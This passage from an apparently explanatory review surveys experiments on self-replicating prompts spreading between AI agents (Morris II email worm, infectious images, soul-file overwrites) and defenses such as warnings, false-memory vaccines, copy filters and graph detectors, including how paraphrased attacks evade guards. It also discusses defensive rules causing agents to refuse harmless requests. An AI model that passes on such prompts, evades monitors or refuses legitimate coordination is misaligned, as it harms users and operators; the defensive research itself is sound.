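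Sonnet resisted the idea of AI supremacy in the coding team, but it was not immune in general, since the benign ideas spread to some extent in all the models. A model that rejects a harmful message may still pass on a benign one. That is also a problem if the team stops working to discuss an unrelated topic, such as whales.

GPT-5.4's resistance depended heavily on the test. Like Sonnet, it resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B did not. In the chain, however, it was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model on which the experimenters had developed most of the action prompts. Haiku followed the same pattern, resisting AI supremacy but spreading all four actions.

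The two experiments differed in several ways, so the reason is uncertain. Possibly, an extremist ideology is easy to recognize, while an instruction to install a tool looks like ordinary computer maintenance. The chain agents also usually had nothing else to do. Whatever the reason, an operator can't infer resistance to one kind of prompt from resistance to another, and general ability was also a poor predictor of resistance.

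The layout of the team also affected the spread. In one version of the coding experiment, the infected agent could message all five colleagues. In the other, it could message only one, which could then message the rest, and few infections spread beyond that one colleague. Limiting an exposed agent's contacts looks useful, although the prompts came from a search designed for the first layout, and an attacker might do better with prompts made for the second.

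### A simulated social network

An infected agent that sends a direct message gets the recipient's full attention. To test spread without that advantage, Papadopoulos and colleagues built Clawstagram, a local copy of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, where they found no clear sign of sustained spread between agents. Six agents running on Claude and Gemini models first filled Clawstagram with posts and comments, many about consciousness and digital souls.

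Each hop then had two stages. In the first, a clean agent browsed the network, where the newest post carried the prompt, and had to save the prompt to its files. The software then erased the agent's context and moved the network forward two hours, adding new posts. In the second, the agent had to write a post that could infect the next reader.

The experimenters tried both of their search methods on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash and found no prompt that infected a second agent through the first agent's post. Using empty soul files or a harmless message did not change this. Some posts infected their first reader, but that reader's own post was usually a diluted version, mixed with the philosophy it had been reading, and the next agent ignored it.

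The experimenters had some success only with a hybrid attack that did not rely on the agent to copy anything. The agent had to run an installation script, which overwrote the soul file. About 60% of attempts with Gemini 3 Flash spread one hop, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.4, and the attack did not work on Haiku. The experimenters did not test further hops. A program that replaces the soul file also removes any warning kept there, which limits that defense. Preventing the agent's commands from changing the file would block this route whether or not the model was suspicious.

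Clawstagram was small, and some of its features may have made spread harder than on a real network. Returning agents often recognised the same few names, so they may have seen little point in posting the message again. But the ranking system made sure every clean agent saw the infectious post, an advantage an attacker on a busy network would not have.

Prompts can also become more infectious as they spread. In 20-hop runs of the original chain, without the warning, copying errors and deliberate edits produced new variants. Some variants of the cryptocurrency and installation prompts infected more agents per meeting than the originals did. The experimenters had forced these prompts to spread only through the soul file, so the result may not carry over to ordinary use. Still, a defense tested against the first version of a prompt could later have to stop a more infectious one.

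### What the warning might cost

Papadopoulos and colleagues do not report testing whether the warning makes agents refuse legitimate requests. Such refusals would have been hard to detect in the chain, because most of its agents had no work that a refusal could disrupt.

The warning may lead agents to refuse some legitimate requests, because it treats a request to do something and pass it on as the mark of an infection. Such requests are a normal part of office work. Ana might tell her assistant to use the new template for minutes and let the other assistants know, or a lead programmer might tell everyone to stop using a faulty library. If the assistants followed the warning strictly, some of them would keep using the old template.

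An attack-free comparison would settle the question here, as it would for tagging, if the jobs included instructions that need to reach every agent. Without that test, the warning is a very promising defense for agents that chat with strangers but an uncertain one for agents that have to coordinate.

### Explosions in a simulated laboratory

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, did measure both sides for a similar set of defenses. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different roles, including a manager and an engineer that operated a robot. The manager received a normal research task and began assigning work. After the team had processed two messages, the experimenters sent one of the other five agents a malicious instruction designed to make the robot cause an explosion. They excluded the manager as a first target because of its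 authority, and the engineer because it was likely to carry out the instruction directly without spreading it.

The malicious text usually had to pass through several agents to reach the robot, and the agents mostly passed it on in their own words. A run ended when the robot received code for the dangerous mixture, the agents stopped talking, or they reached a message limit. Peigné and colleagues tried 12 malicious instructions three times each, for 36 runs per combination of model and defense. The five models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, two versions of GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini.

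Two of the defenses were rules in the system prompt. The passive rule told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active rule also told them to work against their spread. The other two, which the experimenters called vaccines, were false memories placed at the start of an agent's history, in which it had received a malicious message and handled it safely. In the passive vaccine the agent only refused, while in the active one it also alerted the other agents. None of the memories involved explosions. One concerned a request to send the laboratory's microscope to a given address.

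To measure cooperation, the experimenters took 30 agents from ordinary runs, each with a history of seven messages, and gave them six odd but harmless requests. The table shows the averages across the five models.

| Defense | Runs that ended in an explosion | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3% | 87.1% |
| Passive rule | 12.8% | 52.3% |
| Active rule | 12.2% | 60.7% |
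| Passive vaccine | 16.7% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 10.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine more than halved the explosions and had no measurable effect on cooperation. The rules cut explosions by nearly as much, but agents refused far more requests that were unusual but harmless. The later version of GPT-4o was the most extreme case. With the active rule, its explosions fell from 7 in 36 runs to none, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 16.7%.

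Each explosion rate is based on 180 runs, so small differences between defenses mean little. The active vaccine's improvement is much larger than chance would explain, but its lead over the two rules could be chance, and the passive vaccine's benefit is uncertain. The differences in cooperation are much larger, so these rules almost certainly reduce cooperation more than these vaccines do.

Explosions are also an indirect measure of spread, since a prompt could infect most of the team without reaching the robot. The experimenters therefore had GPT-4o classify the agents' behavior after the attack. Both rules and vaccines reduced the number of messages from compromised agents. The largest reduction was 2.8 messages, for GPT-4 Turbo with the passive rule. The experimenters didn't estimate a reproduction number, so the results can't show whether any of the defenses would end an outbreak in a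 larger population.

GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, gained the most from the active vaccine. It avoided an explosion in only half of its runs with no defense or with the passive vaccine, but in 86.1% with the active vaccine. When an agent refuses silently, the other agents still receive messages only from infected agents, while an agent that raises the alarm also gives them a warning to weigh against the instruction. In one run, the first agent gave in and began to spread the instruction, but the others became suspicious and warned each other, and the instruction spread no further.

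GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, did worse with the active rule, avoiding an explosion in 66.7% of runs, compared with 86.1% of undefended runs. With 36 runs in each group, part of that drop could be chance. Still, an operator who adds a rule to an old or small model shouldn't assume that it can only help.

These figures probably overstate the protection, because the attacks were simple and the experimenters did not adapt them to the defenses. The test was especially easy for the vaccines because the attack came early, when an agent's history was short and the false memory was among its first entries. After weeks of work, the false memory would be one entry among thousands, and software that drops the oldest memories first would delete it early.

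The study's title has become a general term. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses "multi-agent security tax" for the tradeoff in which tighter controls and monitoring reduce harm but make collaboration less efficient. The laboratory results don't support a fixed tax, since the most protective defense was also one of the two that didn't measurably reduce collaboration. Neither do the results of *architecture matters for multi agent security*, a later paper on a different problem. It tested how easily people could misuse teams of agents built on six models, and found no correlation between a team's security and its performance. The arrangement that was safest in one setting was the riskiest in another, which is a reason not to generalise too far from a single laboratory.

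### Why a memory can work differently from a rule

A rule such as "beware of suspicious messages" makes the model decide what counts as suspicious. An odd request from a colleague plausibly counts, so a cautious model refuses it. Because the rule is in the system prompt, the model may apply it to everything it reads.

A memory gives the model a case to imitate. Language models readily continue patterns in their input, so an agent whose memory shows it refusing to send a microscope to a stranger is more likely to refuse similar-looking requests. The memory has little effect on requests that look different. It also shows details of a good response that a short rule leaves open, such as whom to alert and what to tell them.

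Peigné and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the wording of their rules may account for part of the difference. A narrower rule might have caused fewer false alarms. The warning against mind viruses is narrower because it describes one kind of request. It would probably raise false alarms mostly about instructions that agents are supposed to pass along, and less often about requests that are merely strange.

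Vaccines could cause needless refusals too. Malicious and legitimate requests often share their most visible features: they are urgent, come from a colleague and interrupt the planned work. An agent that remembers refusing to ship the microscope might also refuse when it really needs to be sent for repair. Testing six odd requests can't rule this out. A better test would use harmless requests that closely resemble the remembered attack, since an agent is most likely to confuse those with it.

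## Detection tests: self-copy filters and guard models

A detector is separate software that examines the agents' messages, so it doesn't rely on the judgment of the agent under attack, as warnings and example memories do. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi tested the first such detector against their own worm, Morris II.

### How Morris II moved between mailboxes

Morris II targets email assistants that use a person's old emails to write new ones. When Ana asks such an assistant to answer an email, the software searches her mailbox for the most similar messages and adds them to the input of the model, which then writes a draft. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model can use facts that only Ana's mailbox contains, but an email can also affect her drafts weeks after it arrived, even if she never opened it.

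Suppose an email with the tea-rota note is in Ana's mailbox when Ben writes to ask about milk. The software retrieves the infected email as background, the model follows the note, and the draft reply ends with a copy of it. Once Ana sends the reply, the copy stays in Ben's mailbox until he writes about something similar. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this works only if the application stores, retrieves and processes the email automatically, so an operator can break the cycle by removing any one of those automatic steps. The paper treats Morris II as evidence only that such a worm is feasible, since nobody observed it on public email systems.

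Cohen and colleagues simulated the cycle with emails from the American energy company Enron. They gave each of 20 employees a mailbox with 100 real emails and one infected one, and had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 3,000 drafts. A third were replies, a third new emails based on a subject line, and a third expanded versions of text the employee had written. A copy counted only if it matched the original prompt exactly, so the results leave out reworded copies that might still have worked.

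Spread depended on retrieval, as in Lee and Tiwari's simulated town, so the number of emails in the model's input strongly affected it. With 20 emails, about 20% of replies and expanded drafts both leaked private information and passed on the prompt. Drafts based on a subject line did so less often because the subject lines had little in common with the infected email.

The 20% rate is due in large part to the small mailboxes. Picking 20 of 100 emails at random would include the infected one 20% of the time, about the rate Cohen and colleagues measured. In a mailbox of 5,000 emails, a random pick of 20 would include it only 0.4% of the time. A real worm would therefore have to be much more similar to the emails people write than this one was.

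Once the software had retrieved the infected email, the models usually copied its prompt into their drafts. Cohen and colleagues passed drafts along 50 random orderings of the 20 employees, with the infected email always among those retrieved. Until about the 11th hop, more than 90% of drafts still contained the exact prompt and leaked private information, so the prompt survived each hop roughly 99% of the time. By the 20th hop, the rate had fallen to 40–80%, depending on how many emails were in the input. With ten emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% for all 20 hops, while Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped to 64%.

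In the version published in 2025, which calls the worm RAGworm, Cohen and colleagues report that each infected assistant infects 20 others within one to three days. A defense would have to stop more than 95% of these transmissions for each infected assistant to infect fewer than one other on average. The required share is probably higher, because the infected email stays in the mailbox after the third day and can cause more infections.

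### The Virtual Donkey

Cohen and colleagues' filter, the Virtual Donkey, runs after the model has written a draft and before the user sends it. It compares the draft separately with each email that was in the model's input.

It uses three standard measures of shared wording. BLEU counts short runs of words that appear in both texts. METEOR also gives credit for near matches. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. If the tea-rota note is 30 words long, an ordinary reply about the milk might share five or six words with the rota email, while an infected reply shares at least 30 in the same order.

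With ten emails in the input, the filter gets ten scores on each measure and keeps the highest of each. It then combines the three with logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weights the scores, adds them up and turns the total into a probability:

probability of a worm = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × BLEU + c × METEOR + d × ROUGE-L))

The numbers a, b, c and d come from training on labelled drafts. If the probability passes a threshold, the Virtual Donkey alerts the user, who reviews the draft and decides whether to send it. Since the filter only compares texts that already exist, it needs no extra call to a language model. Cohen and colleagues describe the delay as minimal but give no measurement.

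The researchers had the model write 5,000 replies with ten ordinary emails as background, and another 5,000 with nine ordinary emails and the infected one. They trained the filter on 70% of the replies and tested it on the rest. It caught every infected reply and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the others.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Cohen and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter would catch every infected draft, and all of those drafts came from the same prompt. The 1.5% false-alarm rate at that threshold is more informative. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the filter still caught every infected draft, with 2.8% false alarms. METEOR alone caught them all with 1.2% false alarms, so the other two measures added nothing in this test.

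### Worms the filter had not seen

Cohen and colleagues then tried the trained filter on five new sets of 3,000 drafts. Three sets used prompts with a different malicious task, one used 20 other jailbreaks, and one kept the original prompt but replaced the Enron emails with Hillary Clinton's emails from her time as US Secretary of State.

| Test | Infected drafts caught, usual threshold | False alarms, usual threshold | False alarms when the filter has to catch every infected draft |
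|---|---|---|---|
| Original worm | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| New task: cowboy persona | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| New task: advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| New task: phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Other jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Clinton emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

At the usual threshold, the filter handled new worms well and new emails less well. If the reproduction number were 20 and every alert stopped a transmission, catching 98.8% of transmissions would lower it to 0.24, while catching 93.6% would leave it at about 1.3. The same filter could therefore end an outbreak in one company but only slow it in another whose employees write differently.

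The labels may partly explain the last column, where the filter flags so much ordinary mail that it would be useless. Cohen and colleagues labelled a draft as infected whenever the infected email was in the input, even if the model had copied nothing from it. A draft that ignored the prompt couldn't infect anyone, and it would share so little text with the prompt that the filter could catch it only by flagging nearly everything. Counting only drafts that contain a working copy of the prompt would show how much of the problem comes from the filter itself.

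### Ten worms in ten thousand messages

Half of the test drafts were infected, but almost none of the drafts in a working office would be. Suppose an office writes 10,000 messages and 10 of them carry a worm. With a true-positive rate of 1.0 and a false-positive rate of 0.015, the filter raises

- 10 × 1.0 = 10 true alarms
- 9,990 × 0.015 ≈ 150 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in 16 is real. The rates from the Clinton emails at the usual threshold would produce about 9 real alarms and 1,230 false ones, or one real alarm in about 130.

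False alarms are a serious weakness for a filter that leaves the decision to the user, because someone who has dismissed 15 of them may well dismiss the next warning too. If people sent 30% of flagged drafts anyway, even perfect detection would only reduce the reproduction number from 20 to 6. Automatic blocking would prevent users from overriding the filter, but it would also stop 150 legitimate messages.

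Each alarm is more likely to be correct as an outbreak grows. If 1,000 of the 10,000 messages carried the worm, there would be 1,000 true alarms and about 135 false ones. An email provider that counted alarms across all its users could notice the jump from 160 to more than 1,100, even if every user ignored the alerts. This would help contain an already large outbreak but do little to protect the first few victims.

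Cohen and colleagues scored a fixed collection of drafts and did not run a network of assistants with the filter switched on, so these figures don't measure how far the filter would reduce the spread of a live worm. In a live network, the result would also depend on how users responded to the alerts and what happened to the infected emails. Stopping one draft leaves the infected email in the mailbox, where a later search could retrieve it. The filter already calculates which email a suspicious draft resembles most, so the software could quarantine that email too, but the experiment did not include this step.

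### When copying is part of the job

Harmless office emails often repeat long stretches of earlier ones, just as a worm does. For example, Ana might ask her assistant to forward the rota, quote Ben's question above her answer or insert a standard paragraph about holidays. The harmless drafts in the Virtual Donkey's test were all replies that the model composed, so the 1.5% false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how often the filter would flag forwarded or deliberately quoted text.

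Software could exempt text the user asked it to copy. But if Ana forwards the whole rota, the note at the bottom goes with it, and Ben's assistant may obey the note even though Ana's didn't. A better rule might compare only the text the model added, which would reduce false alarms, but the forwarded text would still need another check.

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) detects copying by inserting random marker strings into retrieved documents and checking for them in the output as the model writes. Its experiments tested the method against attackers trying to extract a private document collection. Against a worm, the method would have the advantage of not depending on what the prompt looks like, but legitimate quotation could also trigger it.

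Paraphrases are harder for self-copy filters to catch. "Please copy this note into your next document" and "be sure the following reminder appears in whatever you write next" give the same instruction but share almost no words. METEOR's near matches help with small changes in wording, but not with a new sentence. In the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues, many ideas spread between agents in each agent's own words, and a self-copy filter would probably have missed them. Worms that need exact copying, such as Morris II, are easier to detect.

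Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the Virtual Donkey against an attack adapted to it, and that such an attack might work. They present the defense as a way to make an attacker work harder. The first version of their paper, from March 2024, also describes self-replicating prompts in images and audio. Detecting these would require something other than a comparison of words.

### Guard models that read the messages

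A guard model looks for signs of an attack in a message, whether or not anyone has copied it. The simplest guards, such as the pattern scanner in the personal assistant Hermes Agent, search for fixed phrases. More elaborate ones try to recognise the message's meaning.

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) built a guard of the second kind in *ChannelGuard*. A small model turns each sentence of a message into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares every sentence with 20 stored attack phrases and keeps the highest similarity score. It blocks the message if that score is 0.60 or above, passes on only the first two sentences if it is between 0.42 and 0.60, and passes on everything if it is lower. Scoring each sentence separately prevents an attacker from hiding one bad sentence in a long, harmless message.

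The guard worked well until the attacker changed the wording. It cut the success rate of direct attacks from 80% to 3% on Qwen3-4B and from 77% to 10% on Llama 3.1 8B, both small open models. Hossain and colleagues then rewrote the attacks to avoid the stored phrases while keeping the meaning. Against these versions, the guard reduced the success rate only from 63% to 60% on Qwen3-4B and left it unchanged at 57% on Llama 3.1 8B. Comparing meanings apparently doesn't stop paraphrased attacks if the comparison relies on a short list of known attacks.

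The attacks in these trials did not copy themselves. The large improvements came from checking the user's own message, and when Hossain and colleagues removed only that check, the attacks succeeded almost as often as they had with no defense. The checks on messages between agents rarely had anything to block. The guard did not reduce accuracy on 30 math problems, but such problems contain little that resembles an attack.

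*ChannelGuard* also shows how easily a test can credit a model with stopping attacks that its cloud provider's filter blocked. All 90 attacks through tools and memory failed against GPT-5 running on Microsoft's Azure cloud with no added protection, but Azure's own filter had stopped 54 of them before the model could respond. Moving the same agents to another provider would remove that filter, even if their software stayed the same.

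A full language model should be better than a list of phrases at recognising an unfamiliar attack. Cohen and colleagues considered using one to review every message but objected to the cost and delay. In *INFA-Guard*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared such a reviewer, called Inspector, with other defenses. Some agents in each team tried to persuade the others of a wrong answer, and Inspector, running on GPT-4o, corrected suspicious messages. When GPT-4o mini agents answered commonsense questions, Inspector reduced the share of misled agents after three rounds from 59.3% to 26.9%. With agents built on Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, the share fell only from 79.3% to 76.3%. Inspector also read more than twice as much text as the agents did.

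Guard models can raise more false alarms than a self-copy filter, and the memory classifier in *Share-Borne AI Virus* is not the only example. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a four-agent system in which detection of hijacked agents had a false-positive rate of 49%. Adding an observer layer reduced the rate to 7%, which would still mean about 700 false alarms in 10,000 clean cases.

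In tests, published prompt-injection detectors have generally stopped far fewer attacks when the attacker could keep revising each attack. In *AttriGuard* (2026), raising the limit from 200 attempts to 500 made attacks on earlier defenses even more successful, but not attacks on AttriGuard itself.

### Finding infected agents from the pattern of messages

A message that looks harmless by itself may look suspicious next to the messages around it. For example, if five agents change their answers just after hearing from the same agent, that agent deserves attention. Message-graph detectors use this kind of evidence by treating a team as a network, with agents as points and the channels between them as links.

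*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the detector against which most later detectors are compared. After each round of conversation, the detector converts every agent's messages into lists of numbers and passes them to a graph neural network, a model that combines information about each agent with information about its neighbors. The network estimates the probability that each agent is under an attacker's influence. The detector then cuts the outgoing links of suspicious agents, so they can still receive messages but can't send any in the next round.

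Wang and colleagues trained the detector on labelled conversations between eight agents, then used it on larger teams without retraining. The table gives the share of agents that behaved maliciously or answered wrongly after each round.

| Team | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 agents, no defense | 0% | 6.7% | 18.7% | 25.9% |
| 20 agents, G-Safeguard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
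| 65 agents, no defense | 9.6% | 32.7% | 44.6% | 50.8% |
| 65 agents, G-Safeguard | 6.9% | 8.5% | 9.6% | 11.5% |
| 80 agents, no defense | 0.3% | 5.3% | 17.5% | 22.8% |
| 80 agents, G-Safeguard | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

These results measure spread with the defense switched on, unlike the Virtual Donkey's scores. G-Safeguard stopped the spread in the 20-agent team and slowed it greatly in the others. With 65 agents, the affected share still grew by 14% to 22% per round, so three rounds are too few to tell whether it would have leveled off.

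In teams of eight agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, attacks that tried to make agents misuse their tools affected more agents with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network layouts. In a chain, the share of affected agents rose from 20.8% to 29.2%. Wang and colleagues also note that G-Safeguard can act only after an attack has appeared in the conversation, when it has already affected some agents. Cutting an agent's links doesn't clean its memory either. Other researchers have tried to clean infected image memories in much larger populations of agents.

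The detector was more than 80% accurate at spotting attackers when the agents had different roles, as they would in real work. This figure combines missed attackers and false alarms, which have very different consequences. Wrongly silencing one of ten agents that all answer the same question loses the team one vote, but silencing the only agent that can run code stops the work.

A separate team has reproduced part of the result. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) adapted G-Safeguard to simulated recommendation systems, in which some agents represent users and others represent products. The adapted G-Safeguard reduced the contamination of user agents in every case. The experimenters also tested BlindGuard, a detector that learns from normal behavior instead of labelled attacks, after rebuilding part of it to suit a network where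 some agents have far more links than others. It reduced contamination moderately in most settings.

### Carriers and repaired messages

G-Safeguard's training labels marked only the original attackers. Zhou and colleagues argue that the agents those attackers have persuaded are a separate problem, because they keep spreading the wrong answer after the software has blocked the attackers. In one experiment, they compared a defense that targeted only the attackers with one that also targeted the persuaded agents. After three rounds, the attack success rate under the attacker-only defense was 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for tool attacks.

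INFA-Guard estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. It looks at the agent's latest reply, how that reply differs from the previous one, and the average of all replies so far. It also uses the fact that an infected agent must have caught the infection from a neighbor. If an agent looks infected but is far from any suspect and shows no rising trend, INFA-Guard treats it as a false alarm. Otherwise, it looks for the source of the infection among the agent's neighbors.

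INFA-Guard replaces suspected attackers with copies of a trusted agent and has GPT-4o rewrite the replies of infected agents. In tool attacks on teams of GPT-4o mini agents, the share of affected agents grew from 37.5% in the first round to 67.5% in the third without a defense. It rose from 9.3% to 13.1% with G-Safeguard and fell from 6.2% to 2.1% with INFA-Guard. Most of the team resisted the attack in 98.3% of cases with INFA-Guard, compared with 33.3% without a defense. INFA-Guard's advantage was smaller in 50-agent teams, where 9.2% of agents were affected after three rounds, compared with 17.3% without a defense.

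Of these tests, the rewriting step is the most similar to output rephrasing, in which a model rewords every message before it is sent. Rephrasing could disrupt a worm that depends on exact copying, and it needs no detector. When the agents in *Zombie Agents* condensed their own histories, planted commands lost most of their effect. But a good paraphrase preserves meaning, so it may keep the instruction to pass the note on. The rewriting model also has to read the note and might obey it. Contracts, quotations and computer code often can't be reworded.

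INFA-Guard avoids much of this disruption by rewriting only the replies of agents it classifies as infected. Its guard model used 7% as many input tokens as the agents and 9% as many output tokens. The results can't show how well rewriting works by itself, because GPT-4o had instructions to give the correct answer as well as remove malicious content. In the GPT-4o mini teams, this meant a stronger model was partly doing the agents' work.

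None of these tests used self-replicating prompts. The planted agents argued for wrong answers or tried to trigger harmful actions, and Zhou and colleagues counted an agent as infected when its answer changed from right to wrong. An agent that answered correctly while passing a prompt on would count as healthy, so a detector trained on such labels might miss the asymptomatic carriers that Zhang and colleagues found in OpenClaw. But a worm that leaves the same text in many messages might be easier to detect than a persuasive argument. Only a test with self-copying prompts could show which effect is larger.

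### Checking a message before delivery

G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard both need to observe at least one round of conversation. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this delay by checking each message before it reaches an agent. A neural network estimates how the message would change the recipient and then, over several steps, the rest of the team. A second network, trained only on clean conversations, tries to reconstruct this estimate. It reconstructs unfamiliar patterns less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error suggests that the message is abnormal.

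The threshold is the median error in clean conversations plus three times a measure of how much those errors vary. If the error for any agent or for the whole team exceeds the threshold, the software blocks a message from outside or asks an honest sender to rewrite the message. Shi and colleagues compared this method with earlier detectors on eight-agent teams. The table shows averages over four kinds of attack and four network layouts.

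| Defense | Attack success rate | Tasks answered correctly under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 63.8% |
| BlindGuard | 20.3% | 76.1% |
| G-Safeguard | 17.4% | 79.5% |
| XG-Guard | 16.5% | 80.1% |
| SAIGuard | 5.4% | 89.8% |

XG-Guard, like BlindGuard, learns from normal behavior, but it also examines individual words to explain its alarms. SAIGuard's large lead over both comes mainly from tool attacks and poisoned memories. For prompt injection, the attack most like a self-replicating prompt, it let through 8.5%, compared with 9.1% for XG-Guard and 9.4% for G-Safeguard. The experimenters also gave SAIGuard an advantage it might lack in practice by replacing each malicious prompt it detected with a harmless one. An office assistant that blocks a poisoned document usually has no clean copy to use instead.

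The improvement in correct answers shows that these detectors repair some of the damage during an attack. It doesn't measure the harm they do when there is no attack and every message they block is useful.

On poisoned memories, 98.4% of SAIGuard's alarms were correct (its precision), and it caught 99% of the harmful messages. But the teams had three attacks for every eight agents. If three in eight messages were harmful, those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1%. In the office with 10 worm messages among 10,000, the same detector would raise about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones, so its precision would fall to about 9%.

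## Population simulations: spreading a cure and cleaning infected memories

Blocking an infected agent's messages leaves its memory infected, so two research groups tested defenses that act on the agents' memory, using simulated populations of 128 agents. Both used a design that Gu, Zheng and colleagues introduced in *Agent Smith* (2024), where the infection was a picture instead of text.

### One picture, a million agents

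Each agent in the original simulation ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images as well as text. Each agent had an invented character, a record of its last three chats and an album of ten pictures. In every round, the software paired the agents at random and had one agent in each pair question the other. The questioner wrote a short plan for the chat, and a retrieval program chose the picture in the questioner's album that best matched the plan. After the two agents discussed the picture, the software added it to the answering agent's album and removed the oldest one.

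Gu and colleagues altered one picture so that the retrieval program would choose it for almost any plan and an agent looking at it would repeat a harmful sentence. Passing on a picture was part of every chat, so the researchers didn't have to persuade an agent to copy anything.

With 256 agents and the picture starting in one album, 23% of the agents had repeated the sentence by round 8, 94% by round 16 and almost all by round 24. An attacker who infected one new agent by hand each round would have reached only one in eight after 32 rounds. In a run with a million agents, the infection reached nearly all of them before round 32. The experimenters started that run with the picture in 1,024 albums to save computation, although the paper's opening figure describes it as starting from one agent.

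Starting from one album instead of using the shortcut would have delayed the outbreak but not prevented it, because the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the population. Until clean agents become scarce, each round multiplies the number of infected agents by about the same factor. By Gu and colleagues' formula, a thousandfold increase takes about 14 rounds if every attempt to pass on the picture succeeds and no agent recovers.

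Randomly flipping, resizing and compressing pictures in transit also failed to stop the infection. The experimenters had designed the infectious picture to survive such changes, and the infection rate still climbed to around 90% before it began to fluctuate.

### The paired-chat equation

Let r be the share of agents that carry the picture, β the chance that an infected questioner infects a clean partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. A clean agent catches the picture if it is answering in that round (a chance of ½), its partner is infected (r) and the picture gets across (β). Clean agents make up 1 − r of the population, so each round adds ½βr(1 − r) to the infected share, while recovery removes γr:

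dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr.

The right-hand side equals r × [β(1 − r)/2 − γ], so the infection grows only while the part in brackets is positive. That part is largest at the very start, when r is close to zero and it is nearly β/2 − γ. If β is at most 2γ, the infection shrinks from any starting level and eventually dies out. If β is larger, the infected share settles where the brackets equal zero, at

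r = 1 − 2γ/β.

With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the share of agents carrying the picture settles at 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%, even as individual agents keep recovering and catching it again. Gu and colleagues also assumed that a carrier has a 95% chance of showing symptoms in a given round, so 71.25% of the population is visibly infected. The reproduction number is β/(2γ) = 4, and it equals one at the threshold β = 2γ.

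Halving β to 0.4 or doubling γ to 0.2 would lower the resting level only to 50%. To end the outbreak, a defense has to bring β down to 0.2 or γ up to 0.4, or combine smaller changes to both. The outbreak could still fade slowly. At β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, exactly on the threshold, it would take almost 1,000 rounds to fall from 75% to 1%. With γ doubled to 0.2, the same fall would take about 38 rounds.

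The equation treats γ as constant, so it overestimates any defense that relies on forgetting. Agents receive a picture only when they answer, about every second round, so an album that holds two pictures drops each one after roughly four rounds. That suggests a γ of about 0.25 and, even if β were 1, an infection rate that settles at 50%. Yet when Gu and colleagues tried two-picture albums, the infection still passed 90% at around round 23, though it took longer to spread. A likely reason is that each new copy of the infected picture restarts the roughly four rounds an agent needs to recover. Once most agents are infected, nearly every picture that arrives is another copy, so agents stop recovering.

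### A cure that spreads by the same route

Gu and colleagues left the design of a practical defense as an open problem. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) responded with a harmless picture that spreads in the same way as the infectious one. They assumed that a defender could modify only a few agents in a large population, and protected 4 of 128, or about 3%.

A language model checks the answers that a protected agent gives. If an answer looks harmful, the agent's software makes a cure, a harmless picture that scores slightly higher in retrieval than the infected picture that produced the answer. The software can make the cure from the infected picture or from an ordinary one. The cure replaces the infected picture in the protected agent's album, then spreads to other agents through ordinary chats. Those agents may still have the infected picture, but their retrieval programs now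 rank the cure higher. One agent, Mary, caught the infection in round 3 and was spreading it by round 4. It received the cure in round 25 and passed that on in round 26.

The table gives results for an attack that altered only a thin border around the picture, with the cure made from the infected picture.

| | Infected at round 16 | Infected at round 32 | Infected at round 50 | Peak | Ever infected by round 32 |
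|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 62.5% | 90.6% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Cowpox | 27.3% | 63.3% | 1.6% | 75.8% | 91.4% |

Cowpox ended the outbreak, but only after most agents had been infected. The other attacks followed a similar pattern, with infections peaking at 55% to 78% of agents and falling to at most 3.1% at round 50. Whether this counts as success depends on the harm. An agent that repeats an offensive sentence for 20 rounds and then stops has largely recovered. But if a single infected reply can leak Ana's files, the last column matters most, and Cowpox improved it by less than ten percentage points.

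The cure comes late because a protected agent first has to receive the infected picture. When 10% of the population is infected, four protected agents together receive it at most 4 × ½ × 0.1 = 0.2 times per round, or once every five rounds. With 16 protected agents, the cure appeared earlier and the infection peak fell to about 40%. In a population of 512 with still only four protected agents, the peak was later and higher.

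However, recovery speeds up as the cure spreads. If a cured questioner has a 0.8 chance of converting an infected partner and half the population is cured, each infected agent has a ½ × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 chance of recovering in a round. Wu and colleagues proved that the infection eventually disappears if cured agents convert infected ones more readily than the reverse. Their proof assumes that agents keep the cure, but agents with small albums lose it and become vulnerable again.

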